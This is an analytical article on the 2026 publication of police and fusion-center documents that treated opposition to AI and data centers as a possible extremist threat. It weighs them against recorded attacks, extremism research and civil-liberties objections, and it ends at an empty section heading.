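# What the 2026 leaks about surveillance of AI critics mean for anti-AI and AI safety activism

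## What did the documents published in May and June 2026 show?

In late May and early June 2026, three American news outlets published parts of internal police and intelligence documents about opposition to artificial intelligence ("the 2026 documents"). WIRED magazine published first, on 26 May, followed by national security journalist Ken Klippenstein's newsletter on 28 May and The Intercept, an investigative news site, on 1 June. In the passages that drew attention, officials, mostly analysts in city and regional police intelligence offices, treated anger at AI and at data centers (large buildings full of computers that run AI systems) as a possible source of violence.

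Americans object to AI for different reasons. Data center opponents are residents and local groups who try to stop or limit a data center near them, often over electricity bills, water use or noise. AI risk advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and they campaign to slow, stop or regulate it. Gallup found in May 2026 that seven in ten Americans oppose building an AI data center in their area. Klippenstein's *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics* contrasts that figure with the police warnings. What the monitoring means for any of these people depends first on what the documents contain and who wrote them, and some early coverage was unclear about both.

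### Fusion centers, bulletins and suspicious activity reports

Many of the documents come from fusion centers, offices where federal, state and local police share intelligence. The United States has about 80 of them, and they spread after the attacks of September 2001. State and local bodies own and operate them, according to *Fusion Center Locations and Contact Information*, a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) page, and each state's governor designates them. Federal grants still supplied about a third of their money in 2017, according to DHS figures cited by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. DHS also places intelligence officers in the centers, where they work directly with local analysts, as NACCHO (2026), the association of county and city health officials, explains.

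These offices mostly produce bulletins, short intelligence reports that one agency sends to others and usually does not publish. In the summer of 2026, reporters asked a fusion center in New Mexico for its papers on vandalism of Flock cameras, which read license plates, and received bulletins that analysts in Florida, Wisconsin, New Jersey and Colorado had written. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* reproduced them. A warning from one city's analysts can therefore reach police across the country within days, even if the evidence behind it is weak.

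A suspicious activity report is a record of behavior that an officer or a member of the public thought might be linked to crime or terrorism. It can be filed even if nobody has broken a law. Virginia's fusion center collects such tips through a web form on a page titled *Do you know the signs of terrorism-related suspicious activity?*, where senders can attach photographs or video and don't have to give a name.

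Nearly every discussion of the documents also mentions National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, which the White House issued on 25 September 2025. In it, President Trump directed federal agencies to work against organized political violence and against groups with views that the memorandum associates with such violence, including "anti-capitalism" and "anti-Americanism". The FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces coordinate the work, according to the White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025).

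### WIRED's thousand pages

The freelance reporter Daniel Boguslaw wrote WIRED's article *US Law Enforcement Warns of "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Hatred Grows*. He had more than 1,000 pages of unpublished reports from DHS, the FBI and fusion centers around the country. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public database of AI incidents lists the article under 26 May in *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026).

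The phrase that made the headlines comes from a five-year forecast by the New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, part of the New York City police. Its analysts thought that a "chaotic atmosphere" brought on by new AI might feed large protests, and that these might "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity", especially in big cities such as New York. They were not describing anything that had already happened. According to Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into...*, WIRED did not find "anti-tech violent extremism" in any public FBI or DHS report on domestic extremism and took it to be a fairly new category. The bureau could point to one case, that of Ziz LaSota, the alleged leader of a group with extreme views about AI that is suspected of involvement in several murders.

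A fusion center in Western Pennsylvania listed "adversarial actors" who might target data centers, including foreign states, criminal groups, homegrown violent extremists and "environmental extremists". The analysts also worried that such actors might use front companies to get at American data, or use the facilities to mine cryptocurrency. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of 'anti-tech extremists'* quotes the passage at length, and it doesn't mention protesters or residents. Most of it could apply to any valuable infrastructure. Only the reference to environmental extremists concerns people with a cause, and the analysts didn't say who would count as one.

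Paperwork from the Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center, which covers the densest cluster of data centers in the world, lists "observation" and "photography" of data centers as suspicious activity, according to Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026). Those terms cover both an engineer scouting a target for sabotage and a neighbor gathering pictures for a zoning hearing. "Watchlist" is Android Authority's word, and the article mentions no list of people.

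A March report from the same Virginia center shows analysts following demonstrations. The news site Spill repeats WIRED's examples, which were several "Tesla Takedown" protests aimed at Elon Musk's car company and a "Break Up With Tech Rager" sponsored by Eject Elbit, a group that campaigns against investment in the Israeli arms maker Elbit. As described, these were protests against particular companies, and none concerned data centers or the dangers of AI. WIRED called the events "constitutionally protected".

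Other documents cover even more mundane activity. Several fusion centers tracked town halls and budget committee meetings where residents complained about data centers, Gizmodo reported. Riethmüller's *Internal documents*, an article for the German technology site heise, also lists critical remarks at municipal council and school administration meetings, and a nonprofit's informational video on the drawbacks of data centers, which analysts had flagged in an earlier security report. Private companies that scan social media for government clients also supplied some of the material.

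The documents show that meetings and marches appear in the same stream of police reporting as plots and killings. Gizmodo, following WIRED, went further and described all of this, from a murder case to a budget committee, as one emerging umbrella of anti-tech extremism. That label comes from the New York report. The passages the outlets quote don't show the Virginia or Pennsylvania analysts using it, or any analyst applying it to a person who spoke at a council meeting. Even without the label, appearing in that reporting may be bad enough for someone whose remarks at a public meeting ended up there.

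### The Capitol Police note

Two days after WIRED's article, Klippenstein published an account of an "Intelligence Note" that Boguslaw had given him. The US Capitol Police, the force that protects Congress, produced the note in April 2026, and the force's Intelligence Services Bureau sent it to police organizations and fusion centers across the country. The bureau was created in the years after the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and the Capitol Police name Ravi Satkalmi as its director.

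Its stated purpose was to inform officers about "recent threats and attacks likely linked to grievances concerning data centers". Klippenstein interprets it as a response to gunfire at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman who had backed a data center. But the bureau also wrote that, as of April 2026, the force "is not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress". Threats against Congress had risen by nearly 58% in 2025, to a new record, according to FOX 5 DC's *Capitol Police*.

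The bureau still predicted that AI policies in Congress and in local communities would probably keep drawing opposition, "increasing potential concerns for public officials". The analysts quoted two social media posts as examples. In one, the writer promised "violence over words" if officials kept voting for data centers, and in the other, the writer called it logical to threaten the politicians who make the decisions. The analysts noted that neither post was an actionable threat. Their other examples were older or more distant crimes, including a 2021 plot to bomb a data center in Northern Virginia. They spent a full page on threats against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whom the Capitol Police have no duty to protect.

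The bureau also recorded ordinary objections to data centers: energy costs, damage to the environment, lost jobs and the possibility that the government might use AI "to spy on Americans". The passages in Klippenstein's article show analysts reading public posts and writing down what they found. Klippenstein presents the note as Congress spying on public opposition and calls the bureau Congress's own CIA, but the passages do not show the bureau opening files on named critics, infiltrating a group or intercepting anyone's messages.

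### The Philadelphia bulletin

The last document to become public is the oldest of the three with a known date, and outsiders can read it most closely. The Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department, appears to have produced it on 4 December 2025. It names no author. Its data center section fills about three of 13 pages, and an office in Oregon seems to have written the next section, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could...*. The newspaper could not independently verify the document, but the police did not dispute it when reporters called.

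The center's main judgment was that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centers, physically or digitally. The FBI and DHS use "domestic violent extremist" for a person based in the United States who pursues political or social goals through unlawful violence. The Philadelphia analysts meant white supremacists, anarchists and an online subculture that the FBI labels nihilistic. They put "medium confidence" in the threat to data centers in the region, a grade that reflects how good analysts think their evidence is. They acknowledged "a lack of specific information on plans to target" data centers near the city, but predicted that extremists "will likely escalate their targeting of AI data centers", which implies that some targeting was already under way.

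The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* describes the analysts' evidence. An unnamed user wanted to "burn down" data centers. A post on a local anti-capitalist blog called for a "Butlerian Jihad Against AI", a reference to the revolt against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and included a cartoon of an old computer stuck full of arrows. A meme on a local Facebook account was about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centers. According to the analysts, commenters under the meme had discussed a planned Amazon site near Berwick, Pennsylvania, as a "potential target", which is the closest the bulletin comes to naming a place. The Intercept found other copies of the meme that had nothing to do with any particular building. The analysts also cited a thread from a DHS report in which image board users talked about magnets, explosives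 and an electromagnetic pulse. They wrote that people online had discussed tactics ranging from hoax calls and arson to nuclear material.

Some of this is talk that a police officer could reasonably want to know about. The trouble starts with the signs that the analysts told their colleagues to watch for. Three more data centers were planned around Philadelphia, which already had roughly 16, and the bulletin gives these indicators of a rising threat in the short term:

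- more "disruptive First Amendment activity" against AI data centers
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centers
- "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" that result from them

Police use "First Amendment activity" to mean protest and other conduct protected by the constitutional rights to speech, assembly and petition. Only one of the four indicators, vandalism, is plainly a crime. An analyst who followed the list literally would record a growing danger of extremist violence if enough people in the suburbs complained about their electric bills. The center's own wording is the strongest evidence in any of the 2026 documents that police analysts treated lawful opposition as a warning sign.

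It is harder to tell how much of the monitoring the Philadelphia police did themselves. The center listed its sources as "online news articles, a journal article, and DHS open-source information reports", so federal analysts may have collected some of the posts and passed them down. No officer has admitted to tracking critics of AI. The Intercept's headline describes the police as admitting it, but any admission is in the bulletin.

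### Who wrote what

Headlines soon moved the label from New York to Washington. Da Costa, in *Why the FBI Now Sees "AI Criticism" as Domestic Terrorism*, credits the FBI in the title and then, in the article itself, names the New York police as the source of the warning about unrest. The authorship of the main passages looks like this:

| Author | Answers to | Date written | First published |
|---|---|---|---|
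| New York Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau | New York City police | Unclear | WIRED, 26 May 2026 |
| Western Pennsylvania fusion center | State and local agencies | Unclear | WIRED, 26 May 2026 |
| Northern Virginia Regional Intelligence Center | State and local agencies | March (report on demonstrations) | WIRED, 26 May 2026 |
| Capitol Police Intelligence Services Bureau | Congress | April 2026 | Klippenstein, 28 May 2026 |
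| Delaware Valley Intelligence Center | Philadelphia police | Apparently 4 December 2025 | The Intercept, 1 June 2026 |

One of the five is a federal body, and it works for Congress. WIRED's tranche includes FBI and DHS reports, but the passages about AI and data centers that other outlets quoted from it all come from New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The closest link to DHS is the image board thread in the Philadelphia bulletin, and readers see the DHS report there only through The Intercept's description of how local analysts interpreted it. The claim that the FBI has created a category for critics of AI therefore goes beyond the evidence. The FBI's interest in guarding data centers predates the current protests. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the bureau's Washington field office helped set up a working group on physical data center security in 2019.

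Gizmodo thought that NSPM-7 made it easier for police to treat some organizing against AI as a threat. Patel (2026), in *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, argues more broadly that a presidential order has turned the post-2001 system of police cooperation against the administration's opponents. There is good evidence that the White House has influenced local police on another subject, the loose anti-fascist movement antifa. A month after Trump issued an order designating antifa as a terrorist group, a fusion center in the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office sent colleagues a bulletin that took much the same view of the movement and warned about homemade magazines and inflatable animal costumes. Sledge (2026), in *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa*, published the bulletin along with other local police documents that borrow the administration's language.

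The link is weaker for the AI documents. The timing fits, since the Philadelphia center wrote its bulletin ten weeks after NSPM-7, but none of the quoted passages on AI or data centers mentions the memorandum. Long before it was issued, fusion centers had warned police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines, as The Intercept points out. A local analyst in 2025 hardly needed a presidential memorandum to write about data center protests in the same way, though it may well have made such work more welcome.

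### Were the documents leaked?

Tom's Hardware called WIRED's papers "leaked", and that became the usual description. Gizmodo wrote only that WIRED had obtained them. Klippenstein thanks Boguslaw for the Capitol Police note but doesn't explain how Boguslaw got it, and The Intercept describes the Philadelphia bulletin as part of "a larger cache" from local fusion centers. That bulletin is marked "for official use only", which is a handling instruction rather than a classification level. 404 Media got its bulletins on license plate cameras, many with the stricter marking "Law Enforcement Sensitive", through a public records request.

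A restricted marking does not prove that a document was leaked, and agencies sometimes release papers like these when asked. "Leak" would be accurate if an insider had handed them over without permission, but neither Klippenstein nor The Intercept reports that anyone did. "Unpublished" and "internal" are safer words. Boguslaw was also responsible for both the WIRED article and the disclosure of the Capitol Police note, so the first two disclosures were not independent discoveries by separate newsrooms.

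### What the agencies replied

The FBI told Gizmodo that it investigates people who "commit or intend to commit violence and criminal activity" that amounts to a federal crime or threatens national security, and that it had nothing to add. In its reply, the FBI neither used nor rejected the phrase "anti-tech violent extremism." DHS and the New York bureau did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's questions. Klippenstein's article includes no comment from the Capitol Police.

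Sergeant Eric Gripp, a Philadelphia police spokesperson, gave the fullest answer. He told The Intercept that the center respects peaceful advocacy, and that its assessments are meant to give "situational awareness" and do not brand lawful activity or protected speech as criminal. The bulletin does not call protest a crime, but it does call protest an indicator of a threat, which Gripp's statement did not address. Gripp told the Inquirer that officers routinely analyze publicly available information and share what they find with other agencies. He would not discuss the bulletin or say whether the police were still following what people in the region write about data centers.

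## How did commentators respond, and does the record of violence bear them out?

Most commentators on the 2026 documents objected to them, though few denied that some people angry about AI had turned violent. In *Anti-Tech Extremism Worries the Same Federal Government That's Been Fueling Anti-Tech Extremism*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, Brown (2026) warned that the new category could endanger free speech, but also called it "not absurd" to worry about vandalism or violence. The strength of the objections depends partly on what the violence consisted of and whether it had much to do with the residents and protesters analysts had been reading about.

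### The attacks

In the early hours of Monday 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots into the front door of Indianapolis city-county council member Ron Gibson's home while his eight-year-old son slept inside. A handwritten note under the doormat read "No Data Centers", according to The Spectator's *The rise of anti-tech terrorism*. Gibson had recently backed a disputed data center project. The shots injured nobody, and police had made no arrest by late May, Klippenstein reported.

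The note is good evidence of a grievance about data centers, but it doesn't identify anyone. Abrams (2026) says in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project loudly and only one of them took violent action. Without a suspect, nobody can be sure that the shooter was a constituent or had ever attended a hearing.

The attack on Sam Altman came four days later and left far more evidence. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an exterior gate on fire. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026) summarizes the federal complaint, which alleges that he traveled to California to kill Altman and, after attacking the house, tried to set fire to OpenAI's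 headquarters. The authorities found kerosene, a lighter and a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), citing court documents, reported for the Associated Press that he had written about the risk AI posed to humanity and "our impending extinction".

San Francisco prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at the house, according to Hayek (2026), in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder for Molotov Attack*. They also charged him with attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, and federal prosecutors brought explosives and firearms charges. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins called the attack "an attempt on Mr. Altman's life" in Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, replied that the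 case was "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured. His lawyers also said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) reported in May that he had pleaded not guilty and that the state charges carry up to life in prison.

Seth Pendley's case shows that data centers can attract bombers, but his plot can't have been a product of the present opposition to AI. The authorities arrested him in 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and the building boom that followed, and charged him with attempting to blow up a data center in Northern Virginia. By May 2026 he was in prison in Terre Haute, Indiana. The Capitol Police analysts tied him to Congress through his claim that he had brought a sawed-off rifle to Washington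 on 6 January 2021 and left it in his car.

In two later cases, AI was one grievance among many. In May 2026 two self-described ecofascists carried out a deadly attack on a mosque in San Diego. Their manifesto included complaints about "AI slop" and about Vice President JD Vance's ties to the data company Palantir, according to elDiarioAR's *El avance sin control de la IA dispara el extremismo antitecnológico*. In June the FBI announced it had stopped a plot to attack a UFC fight in front of the White House with explosive drones. That plot's connection to technology is very thin. Abrams found it in one affidavit, in which an agent alleged that a suspect had been in contact with a religious, anti-government group and that the group worried, among other things, about data centers using up local water.

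There is one American attack in which prosecutors have described a motive rooted in fear of AI, and another in which a note points to data centers. Neither injured anyone. The San Diego attackers killed people, but they were targeting Muslims. The New York analysts' own example, Ziz LaSota's group, is a small circle rather than a protest movement.

### Is anti-technology violence growing?

Scholars of extremism take the danger more seriously than most commentators do. In *A Silent Escalation*, an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Mauro Lubrano (2026) describes the Altman attack as one more step in an escalation that had gone on quietly for years. Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, defines anti-technology extremism by its ultimate goal, the eradication of technology. Its followers regard technology as a single "mega-machine"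 in which people are cogs. Versions of this idea circulate among anarchists, radical environmentalists and eco-fascists, who justify far-right violence on environmental grounds.

Lubrano finds two kinds of violence. Some attackers target infrastructure and companies because they think the system would collapse if enough data centers, power lines or laboratories failed. Others target people who represent technology, such as executives and researchers, partly for the publicity. Several recent incidents in Europe are of the first kind. Early in 2026 a German group called Vulkangruppe burned power cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity, two years after it had sabotaged Tesla. On the night of the Gibson shooting, an anarchist cell allegedly damaged electrical facilities near Bourges in France and cut the power to arms factories. A few days earlier, police in Rome had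 detained a man who allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers and planned attacks inspired by Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who waged a violent solo campaign against technology in the United States from 1978 to 1996.

It is harder to establish whether these cases show that violence is increasing. Abrams, a researcher at George Washington University's Program on Extremism, wrote in June that the trend "is accelerating", after describing three American cases since April. Lubrano is more careful about numbers, pointing out that few anti-technology attacks have killed anyone, that nobody has compiled a global database of them, and that existing databases often misclassify them. Even Kaczynski frequently appears as an environmentalist. An apparent rise could therefore come partly from journalists and police noticing incidents they would once have ignored or classified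 differently.

Official American statistics don't fill the gap. *Failure to Protect*, a July 2026 Senate Homeland Security Committee report that seems to be the work of the committee's Democratic minority staff, says that in 2025 DHS canceled its contract for a University of Maryland database of terrorism and targeted violence. The university found other money, but it had to choose what to record and left out the attackers' motives. The report also says that the FBI and DHS have not published a legally required report on domestic terrorism since President Trump returned to office. It instead cites a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, of 74 plots and attacks in the United States in 2025. Nihilism motivated 16 of them, and in 32 the ideology was unknown. The report does not list hostility to technology among the motives. A few anti-technology cases may be among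 the unknowns, but there is no sign of a wave of such attacks.

The number of cases also depends on the definition. In November, Abrams's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026) distinguished extremists whose final aim is technological, such as destroying AI or industry as a whole, from those who adopt anti-technology ideas while pursuing another goal. Moreno-Gama, if the charges are true, would belong to the first group and the San Diego attackers to the second. Counting both groups will show a larger threat, but much of the increase will be white supremacists and anti-government militants whom police already had reason to watch.

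The November article also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That is a reason for more research, but it doesn't justify treating a frightened person as a suspect, because far more people endorse violence in surveys than commit it. The association could also arise because some people are generally both more fearful and more sympathetic to violence.

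### The case for monitoring

Police have reason to want warning of the next attack even without proof of a trend. In the first half of 2025, 35% of violent events in the United States targeted government personnel or facilities, more than twice the rate in 2024, according to the Senate Homeland Security Committee staff. In 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a former speaker of the Minnesota House, and her husband, and an arsonist set fire to the Pennsylvania governor's residence. Local politicians who vote on data centers rarely have bodyguards. If one of them had died in April because nobody passed on a threat posted on a public website, few people would have accepted respect for free speech as an excuse.

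Moreno-Gama also gave signs in public. Months before the attack, Lubrano writes, he reportedly spoke in a podcast interview of "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote in his manifesto that he had to set an example if he wanted others to kill. Some people online cheered the attack, and one suggested that it "should be a nightly occurrence", which is why Lubrano worries about imitators. Most critics of the documents would presumably accept an analyst reading public posts to find people who recommend murder.

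It also counts in the police's favor that a bulletin, unlike an investigation, opens no file on anybody, authorizes no wiretap and may lead to nothing more than an extra patrol car outside a council meeting. The Capitol Police analysts played down the violent posts they quoted, which is roughly what careful analysts should do. Private monitors make a similar defense. Rita Katz, the founder of SITE, a firm that supplies intelligence on extremists to police, told WIRED that even "trolling remarks have an informative value" when they reveal the mood of communities linked to real harm. She also reported "a notable spike" in online calls for sabotage of data centers. The New American's *Feds Targeting "Anti-Tech Extremism" as AI Backlash Spreads* repeats both remarks but gives no figures for the spike. SITE sells this kind of monitoring, so a published count would make the claim much more persuasive.

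These arguments justify looking for threats and telling officials about them. They are much weaker as a defense of the broader monitoring that several of the analysts did.

### Is the category too broad?

Spencer Reynolds, a senior counsel at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, made the best-known objection. He told WIRED that the documents continue a long tradition of agencies treating protest, or "simply having strong opinions", as a precursor to violence. He added that suspicious activity reports often concern vague or innocent behavior, and are so numerous that officers can "see what they want to see in the facts". Tom's Hardware reported his remarks and also complained that the analysts had lumped together different ideologies, ordinary concerns and internet trolling.

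The best reply is that signs of an attack are ambiguous until somebody considers them together. Anyone planning to damage a building will probably look at it first. The Northern Virginia center's list of suspicious behavior, which The New American quotes more fully than most outlets did, includes "expressed/implied threat", "testing/probing of security" and "attempted intrusion" as well as observation and photography. A guard who sees a stranger testing the fence at three in the morning should report it. On this view, analysts collect a wide range of information so that a trained officer can later discard most of it.

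That works for fences but badly for opinions, as the April attacks show. The Philadelphia bulletin's warning signs, such as calls for a boycott and complaints about utility bills, would not have helped anyone find Moreno-Gama, who lived in Texas and feared human extinction. Indianapolis had loud opposition before the shooting, but so did a great many places where nobody fired a gun. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such disputes, found hundreds of organizations in 42 states that had formed to block construction. An analyst can't use a warning sign present in hundreds of communities to identify which of them is in danger.

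Reynolds made a related complaint about online monitoring. He told WIRED that firms such as SITE try to extract threat intelligence from anonymous users who write in slang and in-jokes, but in practice end up recording people's views on whatever is controversial at the time. SITE had good reason to issue an alert in January 2025 about a "neo-Luddite" server on the chat platform Discord, where a user had called for attacks on technology executives and power plants. But the same stream of information for police included a video SITE had flagged about the effects of a Meta data center on its neighbors in Georgia. WIRED found nothing in the video that advocated violence against people or property.

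Lubrano's definition is a useful contrast because it has a threshold. A resident who wants Amazon to build somewhere else does not want to eradicate technology, and so plainly falls outside it. AI risk advocates are harder to classify. Abrams's November definition covers extremists who want to destroy one technology, "like AI", and some peaceful campaigners also want the most advanced AI stopped. They share an aim with the extremists but use entirely different methods. A police analyst who sorts people by their aims, rather than by evidence of violent intent, would wrongly class these campaigners as extremists.

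### The precedents

Some commentators objected that American police have done this before. Brown lists socialists, civil rights advocates and antiwar protesters in the twentieth century, then Black Lives Matter activists and critics of the government on both left and right. A columnist for The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise compared opponents of data centers to the civil rights marchers and antiwar protesters of the 1960s and 1970s. The columnist wrote that the police were "convinced" the activists were a new terror threat, which overstates a bulletin whose authors claimed only medium confidence.

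The Senate staff cite a more recent example from President Trump's first term, when, according to a whistleblower, DHS leaders told the department's intelligence office to play down white supremacist violence and play up antifa to match the president's rhetoric. The staff also note that counterterrorism powers created after 2001 mainly affected Muslim, Arab and South Asian Americans, while administrations of both parties neglected the threat from white supremacists. It is therefore hard to treat the problem as unique to one president.

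The history of radical environmentalism complicates the argument, because some of the people the FBI pursued were dangerous. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* credits the crackdown after September 2001, and especially the FBI's Operation Backfire (2004 to 2008), with significantly reducing eco-radicalism in the United States. The police can fairly cite this as a success, but Operation Backfire was a criminal investigation into arson and sabotage, with suspects and charges. It therefore offers a precedent for finding whoever shot at Ron Gibson's door but little support for counting boycott calls as a sign of coming terrorism.

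The precedents show that American police have repeatedly mistaken dissent for danger, so their assurances deserve some skepticism, but the precedents can't show what a particular office did in 2026. Brown predicted that the new label could justify monitoring protesters' group chats and using federal agents to watch peaceful protests. The Northern Virginia center did follow lawful demonstrations, which is close to the second part of that prediction. No passage that the outlets quote describes police reading private chats.

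### Could the label make violence more likely?

The technology blog Techdirt published the gloomiest forecast, in *Feds Begin Targeting 'Anti-Technology Extremists'*. The author wants a friendly public debate about where AI is useful, with skeptics fully involved, and thinks this becomes impossible once the government calls one side extremists. People would harden their positions, and AI would become a partisan issue. The author says violent people have no place in the debate, but predicts that the administration will not limit the label to them. To show how broadly the label might be applied, the author asks whether Pope Leo XIV is an extremist for writing an encyclical calling for AI to serve all of humanity.

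Some of this rests on a misreading. The writer blames "the Trump administration's decision" for a label that came from New York, and assumes that the government applied it publicly, when most people who know about it learned of it from journalists. A secret label can't by itself alienate people who don't know it exists, though it can still do harm, since it may change how an officer treats a protester.

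Lubrano makes a more careful version of the argument. If governments ignore, condemn or repress people's worries about technology, he writes, grievances may escalate and the risk of extremism may rise. Treating anti-technology feeling as a security threat also helps the most radical factions, who can present it as proof that peaceful methods are useless. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws a parallel with the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers who began by asking for negotiation, regulation and protection. Some turned to breaking machines only after these efforts repeatedly failed.

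This is plausible, but it is still a prediction, and the American cases don't test it. The shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman both happened in April, weeks before anybody outside law enforcement had read the documents, so neither can have been a reaction to them. HSToday's account of the environmentalists suggests that firm policing can also shrink a violent movement. Both effects could be real, since arresting arsonists and putting law-abiding people under suspicion are different policies. The Luddite parallel is about officials who refused to listen. Monitoring might make officials even less willing to listen, or a council might read a police warning and still take residents' objections seriously. Whether monitoring frightens people into silence is a separate question that researchers have studied.

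Others think the provocation comes from the people who promote AI. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, blames the doom-laden language of industry leaders, and quotes Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic on the dangers of their own technology. She notes that Moreno-Gama told podcast reporters before the attack that AI would probably end the human race. Toning down the rhetoric is a problematic remedy because some of those who warn about AI sincerely believe the warnings, and she also calls it healthy for companies to be open about risks. Her better suggestion is that companies that give such warnings should also act on them by developing AI more carefully.

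### Washington's interest in AI

Many critics doubt that the government can be a neutral judge of opposition to an industry it is helping to build. Veronika Kyrylenko makes this case in The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist organization well to the right of most Republicans. She cites estimates that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and other large operators will spend $700 billion to $750 billion on AI in 2026, and describes how the administration has sped up permits, expanded federal use of AI and drawn support from investors such as Marc Andreessen. She writes that communities bear the physical burden. WIRED briefly made the same connection, describing a presidency that has invested heavily in the spread of data centers. Abrams adds that the Justice Department has argued that xAI, Musk's AI company, is "vital" to national security.

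The interest is real, but it is harder to use as an explanation of the documents because local analysts wrote most of the main passages. Nobody has produced an instruction from a federal official or a company telling them to write about data centers. They had an obvious reason of their own to do so, since police routinely worry about expensive buildings that many people depend on. The analysts could still have been biased without any instruction, if they had absorbed the idea that data centers are a national priority and that people who obstruct them are therefore suspect. The bulletins are consistent with that, but they would probably look much the same if the analysts were only being cautious.

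Brown, who is also on the economic right, accuses the government of nearly the opposite. She says politicians of both parties spent a decade stirring up hostility to technology companies, summoning chief executives to Congress and blaming them for everything from sex trafficking to teenage suicide, and now federal agencies are alarmed by the result. She calls much anti-technology feeling illogical and wants less regulation. Kyrylenko thinks people are right to fear data centers, which she calls the backbone of a "digital prison" of surveillance, digital IDs and programmable money. Although they disagree about AI, regulation and what Washington has been doing, both think the police should leave lawful critics alone.

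That agreement extends to the left, for different reasons. The coverage in The Intercept (2026) and the Inquirer column focus on police who watch people for what they post, while Kyrylenko blames an alliance of Big Tech and the "Deep State". Yet she quotes the same NAACP Legal Defense Fund lawyer at length and attacks NSPM-7, a Republican president's memorandum, in terms that a left-wing paper could print. She would leave real violence to local law enforcement, an odd remedy because local and regional police produced most of the passages she objects to.

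The local movements are just as mixed. Turning Point's *US Law Enforcement Prepares for "Anti-Tech" Unrest*, a short magazine notice, calls data center protest one of the most bipartisan movements in the country and reports that 92% of voters in Virginia think politicians are failing to manage the industry's growth. This weakens the New York forecast in one respect, because a category that includes John Birch Society readers worried about digital IDs, environmentalists worried about rivers, and homeowners worried about noise doesn't describe a group that could plan together. The right isn't united against the police view either. The Spectator, a conservative magazine, admitted that one should hesitate to draw grand conclusions from a single gunman, but argued that he was not alone.

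### Does it divert police from deadlier threats?

The last main objection is that analysts who read posts about data centers have less time to spend on people planning massacres. The Senate committee's *Failure to Protect* seems at first to support this objection strongly. It concludes that the administration has moved counterterrorism resources away from lethal threats and toward the president's political opponents, and it recommends that Congress revoke NSPM-7. It also reports that the Justice Department and the FBI have lost more than 15,000 employees, and that in May 2025 an order to put immigration enforcement first affected 45% of the agents in the FBI's 25 largest field offices.

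But the report is not about AI, and in nearly 40 pages the staff never mention critics of AI, opposition to data centers or anti-tech extremism. Their examples of diverted effort are immigration raids, drug cartels and antifa. Anyone who cites the report against the 2026 documents is extending its argument to a subject it does not cover.

Three details in it bear indirectly on the AI documents. According to leaked emails, the FBI briefed fusion centers on NSPM-7 and how they could support it, which would give federal priorities a route into local offices. In a leaked draft of its 2026 threat assessment, DHS added "class-based or economic grievances" as a possible motive for violence without defining the phrase. An analyst could apply it to a person who is angry about lost jobs or electricity prices. The White House gave Reuters a list of liberal organizations that it accused of helping to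 finance or plan violent protests, and its grounds included two incidents of vandalism at Tesla dealerships. The staff say the White House offered no evidence.

The police have a decent defense against the charge that they spent too much effort on opponents of AI. An analyst could have written the Philadelphia bulletin's three pages on data centers in a few days. No published figure shows how many hours any office has spent on opponents of AI, and the total may well be small compared with the work of the thousands of agents moved to immigration. The Philadelphia analysts also did not follow the White House's view of terrorism very closely. They named white supremacists as a danger to data centers, while the administration's May 2026 counterterrorism strategy does not mention white supremacists, as the Senate staff point out. The stronger complaint about the bulletin's pages on data centers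 is that they were partly wrong and that officers elsewhere may have believed them.

### What the researchers would do instead

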